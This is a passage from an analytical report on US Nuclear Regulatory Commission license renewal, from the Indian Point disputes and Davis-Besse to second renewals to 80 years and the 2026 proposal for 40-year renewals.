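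Turk and colleagues appealed on behalf of the NRC staff. They argued that the board had misunderstood how transformers work and how well owners can monitor them, and that its decision contradicted established guidance. The commissioners reversed the board in March 2015, in decision CLI-15-6. Neil Sheehan, an NRC spokesman, told the public radio station WAMC that transformers were active because they "power on and off periodically".

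That explanation does not settle much, since water in a pipe also starts and stops. The staff's point about monitoring is better, because it fits the reason the NRC gave in 1995 for leaving out active parts. An owner can measure a transformer's temperature and output, and can test the oil in many large transformers for gases that form when the insulation breaks down. But a transformer is more like a reactor vessel in one respect, since its insulation can weaken for years while the output voltage stays normal, and then fail suddenly.

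The NRC needs to know whether ordinary maintenance will reveal a component's aging in time, and it uses whether the component is "active" as a proxy. The proxy works well for pumps and pipes, but the board and the commissioners could disagree about whether transformers are "active" while mostly agreeing about the equipment itself.

On May 9, 2015, two months after the decision, Unit 3's main transformer failed. The reactor shut down automatically and stayed off for sixteen days, according to Entergy's *Indian Point Unit 3 Back in Service, Generating Electricity Following Transformer Replacement* (2015). Riverkeeper counted three transformer failures at the plant in eight years. These failures give some reason to doubt that it is enough for a transformer to be easy to test, because the owner also has to test it often and act on the results. They don't prove that the board was right, since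 a main transformer, which sends a plant's power to the grid, may not have been among those in dispute.

### Davis-Besse and the Fukushima orders

The NRC can leave so much out of a renewal review only if its continuing oversight deals with the rest. Spano's petition cited the corroded vessel head at Davis-Besse in Ohio as a reason to doubt that oversight.

By 2002, boric acid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the reactor's coolant. There had been signs of trouble for years. Rust had clogged air filters inside the containment so quickly that workers had to keep replacing them, and during a refueling outage in 2000 they found rust-colored deposits on the vessel head. Neither the owner nor the NRC worked out what was happening. In late 2001, NRC staff prepared an order that would have shut the plant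 by the end of December so that its nozzles could be checked for cracks, then agreed to let it run until February.

This is strong evidence that oversight can miss a serious problem, but weaker evidence for the change Spano wanted. A vessel head is passive and long-lived, so renewal reviews already cover it, though a review at Davis-Besse would probably have come too late. The owner also had a program for controlling boric acid corrosion, which the NRC had required of plants like Davis-Besse since 1988. A reviewer who checked the description of that program might well have approved it, because a renewal review is better at finding that an owner lacks a program than that the owner neglects one.

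The NRC's response to the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 supports its position more directly. An earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Japanese plant, and three reactors melted down when their operators could not keep the fuel cool. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plant owners to prepare portable pumps, generators and other means of cooling their reactors and spent fuel after a disaster worse than their plants were designed for.

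The order took effect immediately. According to Entergy, its plants had to comply before restarting from the second refueling outage after it submitted a plan, or by the end of 2016, whichever came first. Indian Point Unit 3's compliance date was March 24, 2015. The order applied both to Indian Point Unit 2, which had eighteen months left on its license, and to Oyster Creek, which had received its renewed license three years before. If the NRC had left these improvements to renewal reviews, plants that had already renewed might have gone another twenty years without them.

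Oversight was slower on earthquakes. A commenter on the 2005 petitions complained that older plants did not have to meet new seismic standards. The NRC replied in 2006 that existing designs still gave adequate protection, and that it had begun studying newer earthquake estimates for the central and eastern United States. It did not require all owners to re-evaluate their earthquake hazards until March 2012, after Fukushima. The NRC can issue an order to every plant at once, but it has no deadline, like a license's expiry date, that forces it to decide whether to do so.

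### Running past the end date

Entergy applied for renewal in April 2007, more than six years before Unit 2's license was due to expire. The case moved quickly at first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit Nos. 2 and 3* lists both an opportunity to request a hearing and audits of the aging programs in August 2007. A renewal with a hearing usually took about 30 months, according to World Nuclear News. But the case was still open when Unit 2's license reached its end date at midnight on September 28, 2013.

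The reactor kept running because, under section 2.109 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, a license does not expire while a renewal application is pending if the owner applied at least five years before the end date. The Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to the License Renewal of Indian Point* (2015) describes how this rule, known as timely renewal, applied to Unit 2. Unit 3 passed its end date in December 2015.

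Timely renewal protects owners who have done everything on time. Without it, they could lose a plant because the NRC was slow or because opponents prolonged a hearing. But it also means that the end date is no longer a deadline for an owner who has applied. The owner can keep operating for as long as the case takes, without the decision that the end date was supposed to require.

The reactors also kept aging while the renewal review went on. A month before Unit 3's license was due to expire, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was preparing to hold a hearing in Tarrytown, New York, on three safety challenges from the state and Riverkeeper. One was about whether Entergy had an adequate program for embrittlement of the reactor vessels and the parts inside them. By then Unit 2 was more than two years past its original 40-year term, under a license without the conditions that a renewal might add.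 The NRC still regulated the reactor and could have issued an order if it had found a danger, but the reactor had not passed the renewal review.

### The settlement

In January 2017 Entergy agreed with New York State and Riverkeeper to close Unit 2 by April 2020 and Unit 3 by April 2021. In return, the state and Riverkeeper dropped their objections to renewal, and the state agreed to issue the approvals it had been withholding. The state could allow each unit to run for up to four more years in an emergency.

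The licensing board ended its case that March. Three contentions remained by then, and an NRC spokesman told Mid-Hudson News (2017) that Entergy had dealt with them satisfactorily for the period until 2021. A shorter extension gives steel less time to deteriorate, so the closing dates also settled much of the argument about aging. The NRC issued the renewed licenses in September 2018, five years after Unit 2's original license was due to expire, and both reactors closed on schedule.

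Governor Andrew Cuomo had long argued that the plant could not operate safely so close to the country's largest city, according to Utility Dive. New York State could not close it for that reason, because the federal government regulates nuclear safety, and the NRC would not consider the plant's location when reviewing the license renewal. The state had to rely on other legal authority to oppose the plant.

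Under the Clean Water Act, an applicant for a federal license that may lead to discharges into a river needs a certificate from the state that the water will meet the state's standards. Synapse Energy Economics' *Indian Point Energy Center Outage* (2014) explains that Entergy needed this certificate to renew Indian Point's license. New York had refused it in 2010, largely because of the plant's effects on the Hudson River and its fish.

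The state also claimed the right to decide whether renewal was consistent with its coastal policies. According to the New York State Department of State's *Brief for Respondents-Appellants*, Entergy tried to avoid this review, first by filing a motion with the NRC and then by asking the state to rule that the plant was exempt. Entergy also withdrew its coastal filing, saying that the state should have time to see new federal data on the river. In November 2016 New York's highest court ruled that the state could carry out its review. Entergy settled about seven weeks later.

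Both of these powers applied when Entergy asked for a new federal license, so New York would have had neither if the original licenses had lasted until someone revoked them instead of expiring on a set date. Timely renewal weakened the state's position by letting the reactors earn money during the dispute, but Entergy still needed the missing approvals.

Entergy would have faced some of this pressure even if its federal licenses had no end date. The plant needed a separate state permit to use river water, and New York had used that permit process to demand changes to the cooling system. Entergy also said that low electricity prices and rising costs were major reasons for closing. The company might have kept fighting if the plant had been more profitable, so nobody can say how much the end date contributed to the early closure.

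## Turkey Point and Peach Bottom: licenses to 80 years

While Entergy was still trying to run Indian Point past forty years, other owners were preparing to run their reactors past sixty. Part 54 doesn't limit how many times the NRC can renew a license, and it has no separate test for a second renewal. In 2014 the NRC's staff asked the commissioners to amend the rule before anyone applied. The commissioners refused, so the first plants to receive licenses to 80 years, Turkey Point in Florida and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, went through the same kind of safety review as for their first renewals, from forty years to sixty.

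### The staff's proposal

The staff made their case in a paper numbered SECY-14-0016, dated January 31, 2014. They thought that the two principles of 1991 still held, but they wanted some new requirements for the years after sixty. Earls (2014), in slides for the Nuclear Energy Institute, summarized their four options, which ranged from leaving Part 54 alone to making all the changes the staff recommended. The most important changes would have required owners to:

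- assess whether their aging management programs were working, and report aging damage and certain program changes to the NRC;
- wait longer before applying for a second renewal;
- verify that some assumptions in the plant's original design still held.

Smaller changes would have brought the portable emergency equipment required after Fukushima into the scope of renewal and set out what the NRC expected of plants that ran past the end dates on their licenses, as Indian Point had.

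The commissioners discussed the paper with staff, industry and a critic on May 8, 2014 (Julian, 2014, *Service of Commission Meeting Transcript*). Bo Pham, who led the staff's work on second renewals, said the staff had audited three plants already operating beyond forty years. The owners had written their programs for managing aging into plant procedures, but the staff could not always trace from the records how the programs had changed with experience. Pham wanted a requirement the NRC could enforce, because otherwise it would depend on owners to act voluntarily.

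The waiting period addressed the fact that owners can apply twenty years before a license expires. They can therefore request years 60 to 80 on the first day of the first extension, before their programs have any record in extended operation.

The check on design assumptions covered conditions such as the local water table, weather patterns and new industrial plants nearby. Andrew Spano had raised similar concerns about Indian Point's surroundings. But the staff had already concluded that it was better to address such conditions through the NRC's post-Fukushima work, since they could affect any plant, whether or not it was seeking renewal.

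### Why the rule stayed the same

The industry wanted no changes to the rule. In *NEI Comments on Issues Raised in SECY-14-0016*, Pietrangelo (2014) complained that the staff had not estimated the costs or benefits of their proposals and had identified no failures in the existing programs. He also feared that a requirement to keep programs "effective" would let the staff avoid the backfit rule. They could declare an approved program ineffective because it didn't match the latest catalog, then make the owner change it.

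On the waiting period, he cited the NRC's 1991 reasoning about how long utilities needed to build replacement plants. He expected the first application in 2018, and an owner would need about two years to prepare it, so the NRC would have to finish a new rule by 2016.

The objection about preparation time was good. His argument that the staff had found no failures was weaker, because the auditors had found it hard to tell from some records how the programs had developed. An owner's assessment of its own programs might have shown whether the problem was only paperwork.

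The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also favored keeping the rule, provided the staff updated their guidance. The committee did think it important to check original designs and assumptions about sites, according to the NRC's *Response to Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Regarding SECY-14-0016* (2014). It believed the agency could do this with its existing powers and its work after Fukushima.

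One NRC staff member formally disagreed with the paper and wanted applicants to submit an updated probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are. Pham answered that such an assessment would be useful at any time in a plant's life and so did not belong in a renewal rule.

Commissioner George Apostolakis was not satisfied with that approach and asked how the NRC would persuade the public that an 80-year-old design should still be running. At a plant he had visited, he had seen a graph of its estimated risk of core damage falling as the owner made improvements, and he found that more convincing than a promise to manage aging. Commissioner Kristine Svinicki replied that looking for aging, and then either fixing it or shutting the plant, was as relevant an answer as she could think of. Apostolakis was asking about the safety of the whole plant, while Svinicki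 was defending the NRC's 1991 decision to consider a narrower question.

On August 29, 2014, the commissioners rejected the rule change. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2014) recorded the decision without giving reasons. The commissioners told the staff to use guidance, letters to plant owners and voluntary industry programs instead, and to build checks on aging into the NRC's routine inspections. They also named four technical problems and told the staff to press the industry to resolve them before the NRC began reviewing any application.

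John Lubinski, the NRC's director of license renewal, had told the commissioners in May that this approach could work. But he warned that the NRC would lack a "regulatory hook" if an owner chose not to cooperate.

David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists saw nothing inherently unsafe about running a reactor for 80 years, but he objected that Ginna and Point Beach, two plants similar in age and design, had different requirements. Point Beach had to have an aging program for Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that can crack, while Ginna did not, because the NRC had revised its renewal requirements between the two reviews. Changing the guidance does not by itself change the duties of a plant that has already renewed. The Inspector General had found the same problem with corroded containments in 2007.

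The limit on early applications mattered at North Anna in Virginia. According to dates in the NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications*, its second reactor began its first extension on August 21, 2020, and the owner applied for another one three days later. The second reactor had almost no record of its own in extended operation, though the owner could draw on experience from other plants and from the first reactor, which had passed forty years in 2018.

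### The 2017 guidance and its evidence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took public comments on draft guidance for second renewals until the end of February 2016 and issued the final version in July 2017. The guidance consists of a catalog of programs for managing aging in years 60 to 80 and a plan for staff to follow when reviewing applications.

As part of the technical work behind the guidance, the NRC and the Department of Energy sponsored a study by 28 experts from industry, universities, national laboratories and regulators. The experts judged how likely each kind of damage was within 80 years and how well anyone could predict it, but did not consider whether owners could control it. *Briefing on Subsequent License Renewal* (Lubinski, Pham and Gavrilas, 2014) summarized the results for the commissioners.

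These predictions need testing because no American power reactor has yet operated for sixty years. In 2014 the staff counted only about 56 years of operation beyond year forty across all American reactors. Researchers therefore have to rely on models, material from closed plants, and samples that age faster than the plant.

#### Reactor vessels

The experts considered embrittlement by neutrons likely but well understood. Sherry Bernhoft of EPRI told the commissioners that vessel samples had already provided results equivalent to 80 years of neutron exposure, and that the industry planned to get more by putting tested samples back into reactors.

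Richard Reister of the Department of Energy was more cautious. When a commissioner asked whether data supported an 80-year life for a vessel, he said researchers did not yet have that data but would collect it before any plant ran that long. Some scientists suspected that elements other than copper might slowly form clusters in the steel and make it more brittle late in the vessel's life. If so, a prediction that worked well for forty years could underestimate the damage in year seventy.

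The two answers may be compatible. A sample can receive 80 years' worth of neutrons in far less time, but it won't have spent 80 years at a reactor's temperature. If the clusters need time as well as neutrons to form, a fast test could miss some of them. This is a good reason to keep testing samples after renewal, even where the embrittlement formula predicts a comfortable margin.

The experts were less sure about metal fatigue in hot reactor water, where cracks can start sooner than in air. They rated this damage as moderately likely in vessels, and the staff were still studying how to fill the gap in knowledge.

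#### Vessel internals

The metal parts inside the vessel hold the fuel in place and direct the flow of water. They receive far more neutrons than the vessel wall does, and this exposure can make them swell, lose toughness and crack. Mirela Gavrilas of the NRC's research office told the commissioners that this kind of damage had contributed to the failure of a bolt in one reactor's internal parts.

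The evidence was weakest here because existing tests mostly covered relatively low exposures, and researchers could speed them up only so much. They also did not know whether the effects of heat and neutrons added together. The NRC and the industry planned to test much more heavily exposed steel from Zorita, a closed plant in Spain.

Owners can replace some of these parts, so poor predictions do not rule out a longer life. But repairs can be difficult because helium builds up in heavily irradiated steel and makes it hard to weld. In 2014, EPRI and a national laboratory were still developing a welding method that might work. Reister thought an owner's decision might ultimately depend on the cost of repair or replacement.

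#### Concrete

Researchers understood how freezing and thawing damage concrete but knew less about how decades of radiation affect it. Bernhoft said that tests at the radiation levels expected by year 80 had found no appreciable effect on the concrete's strength under compression. The next step was to test concrete at the highest exposures any plant might reach.

The other gap concerned a reaction between the alkali in cement and silica in the stone, which forms a gel that swells and cracks the concrete. At Seabrook in New Hampshire, the reaction had already damaged some structures. According to Gavrilas, scientists understood the chemistry but needed to know more about how fast the damage would progress and how much it would weaken a building. Replacing the concrete under a reactor would be far harder than replacing a pump or even a steam generator.

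#### Electrical cables

Heat and radiation slowly make cable insulation brittle. Researchers had studied both effects for decades, but a cable that has worked normally for years can still fail in the steam and heat of an accident. The NRC was funding research on measurements that might show in advance whether an old cable would survive one. Some of the research used cables from Zion, a closed plant in Illinois.

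Less was known about cables that had spent a long time under water, for example in flooded underground ducts. Owners can inspect and replace many cables, so the main uncertainty about cables is whether owners will find the bad ones in time.

For three of these four problems, researchers were counting on material from closed plants, which has aged in real conditions. There was a dispute over how the NRC should obtain it. Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear group, accused the agency of withdrawing a national laboratory's report on the subject and reissuing it with fewer references to gaps in knowledge. The NRC's staff had openly described several of these gaps in 2014. It matters more whether owners have to supply samples as plants close, since no one can recover them after demolition.

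### Two approvals and a reversal

Florida Power & Light applied for Turkey Point's second renewal in January 2018. The NRC issued the licenses on December 4, 2019, more than twelve years before the plant's first reactor would need its new term in July 2032. The NRC approved Peach Bottom's second renewal on March 5, 2020.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, Friends of the Earth and Miami Waterkeeper had challenged the environmental review at Turkey Point. An owner that can rely on the NRC's generic environmental study has less to analyze for its own plant, and opponents can't dispute the generic findings at a hearing without a waiver.

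The rule that let applicants use these findings referred to "those applicants seeking an initial renewed license". Florida Power & Light was seeking a second one. The company and the NRC staff argued that taking "initial" literally would produce an absurd result, and two of the three judges on the licensing board agreed that the rule covered second renewals. Judge Abreu (2019) dissented, arguing that if the NRC had changed its mind since proposing the rule in 1991, it should amend the rule rather than ask judges to ignore a word in it.

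The board had partly allowed the groups' arguments that the company's report left out required information. It dismissed those arguments after the NRC staff supplied the information in their own draft study, then rejected the groups' new objections. According to Hogan Lovells' *NRC ordered new environmental reviews for subsequent license renewals reversing approved extensions*, the commissioners upheld the board's reading of the rule in 2020. The groups still had appeals pending.

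On February 24, 2022, the commissioners reversed themselves by two votes to one. Jeff Baran and Christopher Hanson formed the majority. Baran had dissented in 2020, and both had dissented on the same point in the Peach Bottom case. Beyond Nuclear had also petitioned against the earlier decision, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC ruling revises subsequent licence renewal process*.

The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2022) begins its argument with the word "initial" in the rule, which the agency kept when it revised the rule in 2013. But the majority's more important argument was about the study. The original 1996 study covered up to 20 years of operation past year 40. An appendix to the 2013 update stated that the update also covered only one renewal, and for that reason kept the old assumptions about population and weather in its analysis of severe accidents. The majority found no technical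 basis in either version for assuming that years 60 to 80 would have the same effects as years 40 to 60.

Some evidence suggested that the study did cover second renewals. The 2013 glossary defined a renewal term broadly enough to include one, and the staff's economic analysis counted owners seeking second renewals among those the rule would affect. The majority answered that the public could not have learned from a glossary that the NRC was extending the study by twenty years.

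Commissioner David Wright called the reversal arbitrary because his colleagues had no new information or arguments. In *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants*, the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, blamed the agency's lawyers for making regulation less efficient to reduce the risk of lawsuits. The majority's reading fits the documents better than the 2020 decision, which required the NRC to read a study of one renewal as a study of two. Still, owners who had planned around that decision had reason to complain.

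The staff could also have avoided the problem. In SECY-14-0016, they told the commissioners that the existing study, with future revisions, was adequate for second renewals, and the industry agreed. The argument in 2014 was about metal, concrete and cables, not the environmental review that later failed.

### What happened to the licenses

The commissioners left Turkey Point's new licenses in force but moved their end dates back to July 2032 and April 2033, when the previous licenses would have expired. Wright supported this part of the order, reasoning that canceling the new licenses might have put at risk any safety improvements the company had made to comply with them. An April 2025 edition of the NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications* describes the same treatment for Peach Bottom, whose end dates went back to August 2033 and July 2034.

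Both plants could keep running because each had at least ten years left on its first renewal. Early approval had left plenty of time to correct a mistake. If the NRC had waited until 2031 to approve Turkey Point, a reversal two years later would have come after the reactor's previous license expired.

The NRC also said it would issue no more second renewals until it had corrected the environmental reviews, Power Magazine reported. This held up applications for North Anna, Point Beach, Oconee and St. Lucie. Surry, in Virginia, had received its second renewal in May 2021, but the NRC did not list it among the affected plants. The commissioners had justified changing Turkey Point's licenses partly by saying that its case was still open, which may explain why Surry kept its full term.

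The NRC staff wrote a separate 240-page environmental review for Turkey Point. In September 2024 the agency restored the plant's end dates to July 2052 and April 2053, according to Nuclear News' *NRC restores expiration dates for renewed Turkey Point licenses* (2024). It had fixed the problem for later applicants in August 2024 by issuing a revised generic study and an amended rule that cover a second renewal, but not operation beyond 80 years.

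### Faster reviews

By July 17, 2025, the NRC had issued second renewals for 13 reactors at seven sites. It finished reviewing Robinson in South Carolina in April 2026 and Hatch in Georgia in June, which brings the total to at least 16 reactors at nine sites. Nine more reactors, at Point Beach, St. Lucie, Browns Ferry and Dresden, were also under review in July 2025. If the NRC has approved them all, the total is at least 25.

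| Plant | Reactors | Application | Decision | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey Point | 2 | January 2018 | December 2019 | 22 months |
| Peach Bottom | 2 | July 2018 | March 2020 | 20 months |
| Surry | 2 | October 2018 | May 2021 | 31 months |
| North Anna | 2 | August 2020 | August 2024 | 48 months |
| Oconee | 3 | June 2021 | March 2025 | 46 months |
| Monticello | 1 | January 2023 | December 2024 | 24 months |
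| Summer | 1 | August 2023 | June 2025 | 22 months |
| Robinson | 1 | April 2025 | April 2026 | 12 months |
| Hatch | 2 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |

The NRC accepts an application before starting its full review, so Hatch's review also took no more than twelve months if counted from acceptance.

The first seven sites took an average of about 30 months from application to license, or about 24 months excluding North Anna and Oconee, which were waiting when the NRC stopped issuing second renewals in 2022. The recent reviews took about half as long as the earlier ones that the freeze did not delay, and about two-thirds of the 18 months that the NRC had planned for a renewal without a hearing.

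Some of the difference comes from the revised environmental study, which let reviewers again use generic findings for many subjects. The staff had also worked with the 2017 guidance for years and knew where applications usually needed more work. The NRC was under political pressure too. In May 2025, a month after Robinson's owner applied, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to set a one-year limit for decisions on keeping existing reactors running.

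Supporters of faster reviews can reasonably argue that a shorter review need not be less thorough. Reviewers may spend months waiting for an owner to answer a question, and they learn little in that time. By the ninth site, they should also need less time to check a standard program for pipes or cables. Owners had told the NRC to expect twenty more applications by 2034, and repeating the same work for each one would leave the agency less time for unusual problems.

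Critics can argue that a reviewer who finds an unusual problem in month eleven, with a fixed deadline approaching, may accept a promise to deal with it later, which the renewal rule often allows. The Inspector General's 2007 audit lends this concern some support, because most reviewers were already skipping searches of plant records, and a shorter schedule makes that easier to do.

The number of months can't settle the argument, but it would help to compare how many of each owner's programs the staff questioned, how often they checked the plant's own records, and what the owner changed as a result. If the staff questioned and checked as much for Robinson and Hatch as for Monticello and Summer, the NRC probably saved time mainly by reducing waiting and repeated work. If they did much less, with no clear difference in the plants or applications to explain it, the critics would have a strong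 case.

The plants' own performance will take longer to judge. Among the 13 reactors approved by July 2025, Monticello will be the first to pass sixty years, in September 2030. The Summer plant will not reach that point until August 2042, seventeen years after the NRC approved its programs for managing aging beyond sixty years.

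## The 2026 proposal for 40-year renewals

Turkey Point, Peach Bottom and the other plants with renewed licenses received at most twenty years at a time, because an NRC regulation allows no more. In Executive Order 14300 of May 23, 2025, which set the one-year limit on reviews, President Trump also told the NRC to reconsider how long a renewed license lasts and to "extend that period as appropriate based on available technological and safety data" (section 5(i)). Section 2 made it national policy to help existing reactors run longer.

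On July 1, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced its response, a proposed rule titled *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, and published it in the Federal Register on July 16. The proposal is more than 500 pages long and covers subjects from construction to emergency planning. About ten pages deal with license renewal. The rule would double the maximum extension to forty years, change the legal form of a renewed license and let owners apply much earlier.

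### From twenty years to forty

Congress capped each license term at forty years, but the NRC itself set the twenty-year limit on extensions. When the NRC adopted that limit in 1991, it wanted a regular opportunity to "validate and reassess, if necessary, the current understanding of age-related degradation effects". It said it might revisit the limit once it had more experience and more confidence in owners' aging management programs.

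The NRC now believes it has both. Most American reactors have passed year forty and are following the programs it approved. Its inspections have confirmed that owners find and fix aging problems in time, and it has found no fundamental gap in the understanding of aging that owners couldn't address through renewal or ordinary regulation. It also notes that renewal doesn't guarantee that a plant will last until its new end date. The programs are supposed to catch damage whenever it appears, and the owner must then address it before it becomes a safety problem.

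That last point is a good one, because a program that reliably catches thinning pipes will do so in year 47 or year 87, whatever date is on the license.

The NRC has already renewed the licenses of nearly all operating plants once, so most requests for 40 years would cover years 60 to 100 or 80 to 120, which no American power reactor has reached. The record since year 40 is good evidence that owners carry out their programs and that inspectors check them, but it is much weaker evidence of how concrete and steel will hold up in year 90.

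The 20-year reviews also helped produce the good record. In 2014 the commissioners told their staff to press the industry on four technical problems before the first applications for years 60 to 80 arrived. The coming applications gave everyone a date to work toward, though researchers might have studied vessel internals and submerged cables anyway. If owners had already held licenses to year 80, the NRC would have needed another way to create that pressure.

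A longer term would also let differences between plants last longer, such as Ginna's lack of the Alloy 600 program that Point Beach had to have. The newer guidance would apply to a plant like Ginna at its next renewal, and extensions of forty years instead of twenty could double that wait, unless the owner acted voluntarily or the NRC imposed the change under the backfit rule.

### Supersession and tack-on licenses

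The NRC can't simply replace "20" with "40" in its regulation because of how it issues renewed licenses. It now uses a "supersession license," which replaces the old license as soon as the NRC grants the renewal and includes the years left on the old one.

Suppose a plant has 15 years left on its license. A supersession license with a 20-year extension would run for 35 years, within the 40-year statutory limit, but one with a 40-year extension would run for 55. The plant could therefore get an extension of at most 25 years in a supersession license. The owner could get the full 40 only if the new license began on the day the old one ended.

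The NRC therefore proposes to use a "tack-on" license, which would wait until the old license expires and then take effect.

| Extension for a plant with 15 years left | Supersession license | Tack-on license |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | One license of 35 years | 15 years on the old license, then 20 on the new one |
| 40 years | One license of 55 years, which the act forbids | 15 years on the old license, then 40 on the new one |

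The NRC considered both forms in 1991 and chose supersession. It noted that it would have to reconsider if it wanted extensions much longer than twenty years. It also thought a tack-on license might fit the Atomic Energy Act better, since the act says a license may be renewed "upon the expiration" of its term.

The change would make it harder for the NRC to enforce work that an owner must finish before the extended years begin. At Oyster Creek, for example, AmerGen had to complete a three-dimensional analysis of the corroded drywell before the renewed term. A supersession license takes effect immediately, so the NRC can make such work a condition of the license and enforce it. Inspectors can check the work in advance, including during a refueling outage, when they can see parts of the plant that are out of reach at full power. The conditions in a tack-on license would have no force until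 the license began, perhaps fifteen years later.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledged this and asked the public how it should make sure the work gets done instead. It could presumably amend the existing license or issue an order. It would need to settle the details early, because the Inspector General found in 2007 that even senior NRC managers disagreed about when owners had to fulfill their renewal commitments.

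A tack-on license could also go out of date before it took effect. Over fifteen years, an owner might raise the reactor's power, replace major equipment and receive new requirements. The proposal would require the owner to update the waiting license to match the plant's current licensing basis before the extended period begins.

One advantage is that mistakes would be easier to undo. When the commissioners reversed themselves on Turkey Point in 2022, the new licenses had already replaced the old ones, so the commissioners kept the new licenses and changed their end dates. If the new licenses had still been waiting to take effect, the commissioners could have withdrawn them and left the plant running on the old ones.

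### Operation to 100 or 120 years

The possible totals depend on where a plant starts.

| License now runs to | After a 40-year renewal | Does existing NRC guidance on aging cover the added years? |
|---|---|---|
| Year 40 | Year 80 | Yes |
| Year 60 | Year 100 | Only to year 80 |
| Year 80 | Year 120 | No |

NRC Chairman Ho Nieh described the proposal as a path to 40-year renewals and ultimately to 100 years of operation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*.

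Until the NRC updated its newer catalog of aging management programs, an owner who wanted to run a reactor past year eighty would have to consider whether its application needed to add to the catalog. The agency has drafted interim guidance for its reviewers on this question. The guidance will matter more than the new maximum term because it will determine how much evidence an owner needs about year ninety or one hundred.

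The made-up reactor vessel weld from earlier shows why that evidence could be hard to judge. The standard formula gives the weld a reference temperature of about 295°F at year 80. If neutrons keep reaching it at the same rate, the fluence rises from 4.5 at year 80 to 5.625 at year 100 and 6.75 at year 120. The reference temperature then rises by only 8°F, to about 303°F, at year 100 and by less than 6°F more, to about 308°F, at year 120. By the formula, the weld at year 100 looks much like the weld at year 80.

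Even a small increase can matter. With credible test samples and the smaller margin they allow, the weld was at about 267°F in year 80, just under the 270°F limit, and would cross it in about year 88. An owner with a license for years 60 to 100 would need separate approval to operate past the limit for about the last 12 years of the term.

The formula may also miss the effect of the slow-forming clusters that some scientists suspected in old steel. If they are right, the calculation could be most misleading in the years the proposal would add. Section 50.61 would still require the owner to use new results from test samples, so a forty-year license wouldn't lock in the old prediction. But that requirement helps only if the owner still has suitable samples to test.

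The generic environmental findings in the NRC's regulations also stop at year eighty. In 2022 the staff told the commissioners that the underlying analysis "could apply to any license renewal term". The NRC now suggests that owners use that analysis as a starting point beyond year eighty, while acknowledging that the regulations don't adopt its findings for those years. The NRC is being more careful here than it first was at Turkey Point.

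### Risk estimates in the aging review

Whether a part needs an aging management review doesn't currently depend on how likely its failure is to cause an accident. The NRC proposes to give owners the option of using risk estimates to decide which parts need a review and how to show that they will control the aging. NRC staff could also consider risk when deciding whether an owner had done enough.

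The NRC considered allowing this in 1995 but didn't trust the data and models of the time. Since then, it has accepted probabilistic risk assessments for other purposes, such as setting how often owners test equipment. The standards and data have also improved. A better assessment could help a reviewer spend less time on a minor drain pipe and more on the reactor vessel.

The NRC staff member who disagreed with the 2014 paper wanted risk assessments as an extra check on every applicant. Under the 2026 proposal, a risk assessment would be optional, and owners who used one could have less to review.

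The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set limits because risk assessments tend to assign passive parts, such as pipes and walls, a small share of the risk on the grounds that they have rarely failed. But a good record over fifty years doesn't guarantee reliability over the next forty. New kinds of damage may appear, known kinds may speed up, and the same aging may weaken several parts at once. So under the proposal, an owner couldn't drop a part from the review solely because similar parts had been reliable.

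A risk calculation can go wrong by assuming that a part and its backup fail independently. Suppose a plant has two identical pipes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. But if the same corrosion has thinned both pipes, the chance could be close to 1 in 1,000. The NRC chose not to exclude parts with backups in its 1995 rule. A careless risk-informed method could exclude them anyway, and whether it does depends largely on how closely reviewers examine the assumption of independence.

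### Applying at any time

Owners had to wait until the last twenty years of a license to apply for renewal. The NRC explained in 1995 that the wait gave plants time to build up operating experience that might reveal aging problems, while still leaving utilities enough time to plan a replacement.

The NRC would remove the limit and let owners apply at any point in their current term. It says that owners can rely on experience from similar plants because so many plants have now run for more than forty or fifty years. It has already granted several plants exemptions on that basis. Owners could also coordinate applications across several plants or combine them with other licensing work. The rule on timely renewal would stay the same.

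The two changes have a much larger effect together than either has alone. Under the current rule, an owner can apply with twenty years left and receive twenty more, so the NRC has to look at most forty years ahead. Under the proposal, the owner of a new reactor could apply almost at once and receive forty years on top of the original forty. The owner of a reactor that opened in 2030 could apply in 2035 for a license lasting until 2110. The NRC might then decide in 2036, with hardly any test results from the reactor's own steel, whether the owner would manage aging adequately seventy-four years later.

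The problem is greatest for new designs, which may use unfamiliar materials or coolants. The NRC recognizes that its guidance may not fit them and would expect applicants to explain how they would deal with the uncertainty. It could refuse an application that didn't explain this convincingly. A fixed waiting period would be simpler to enforce, but it would delay owners of conventional reactors who can draw on decades of evidence from other plants.

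In 1991 the NRC rejected the idea of extending a new forty-year license by amendment. Under the 2026 proposal, however, an owner could hold permission for nearly eighty years early in a reactor's life, through two consecutive licenses. The NRC would have to review an application first, and each license would stay within the forty-year statutory cap, but the cap would no longer do much to limit how far ahead the NRC could commit itself.

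### Contents and updates

The NRC would also require owners to submit less. Owners would no longer have to list the exemptions from NRC rules that depend on time-limited aging analyses, because they already have to identify and evaluate those analyses. They also wouldn't need a separate section on changes to the plant's technical specifications, because renewal seldom requires such changes and the NRC expects its reviewers to notice when it does.

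The NRC would also ask for less detail when an owner identifies, after renewal, more equipment that needs aging management. A summary in the plant's safety analysis report would be enough, and the owner would need to update the report only if the new equipment changed that summary. The owner would have to keep the full evaluation available for the NRC to audit.

These cuts look modest, and removing duplicate lists should free reviewers for better work. The last cut depends more on inspectors, because it leaves detail at the plant, where it is useful only if someone asks for it. Most reviewers in the Inspector General's 2007 audit didn't search plant records.

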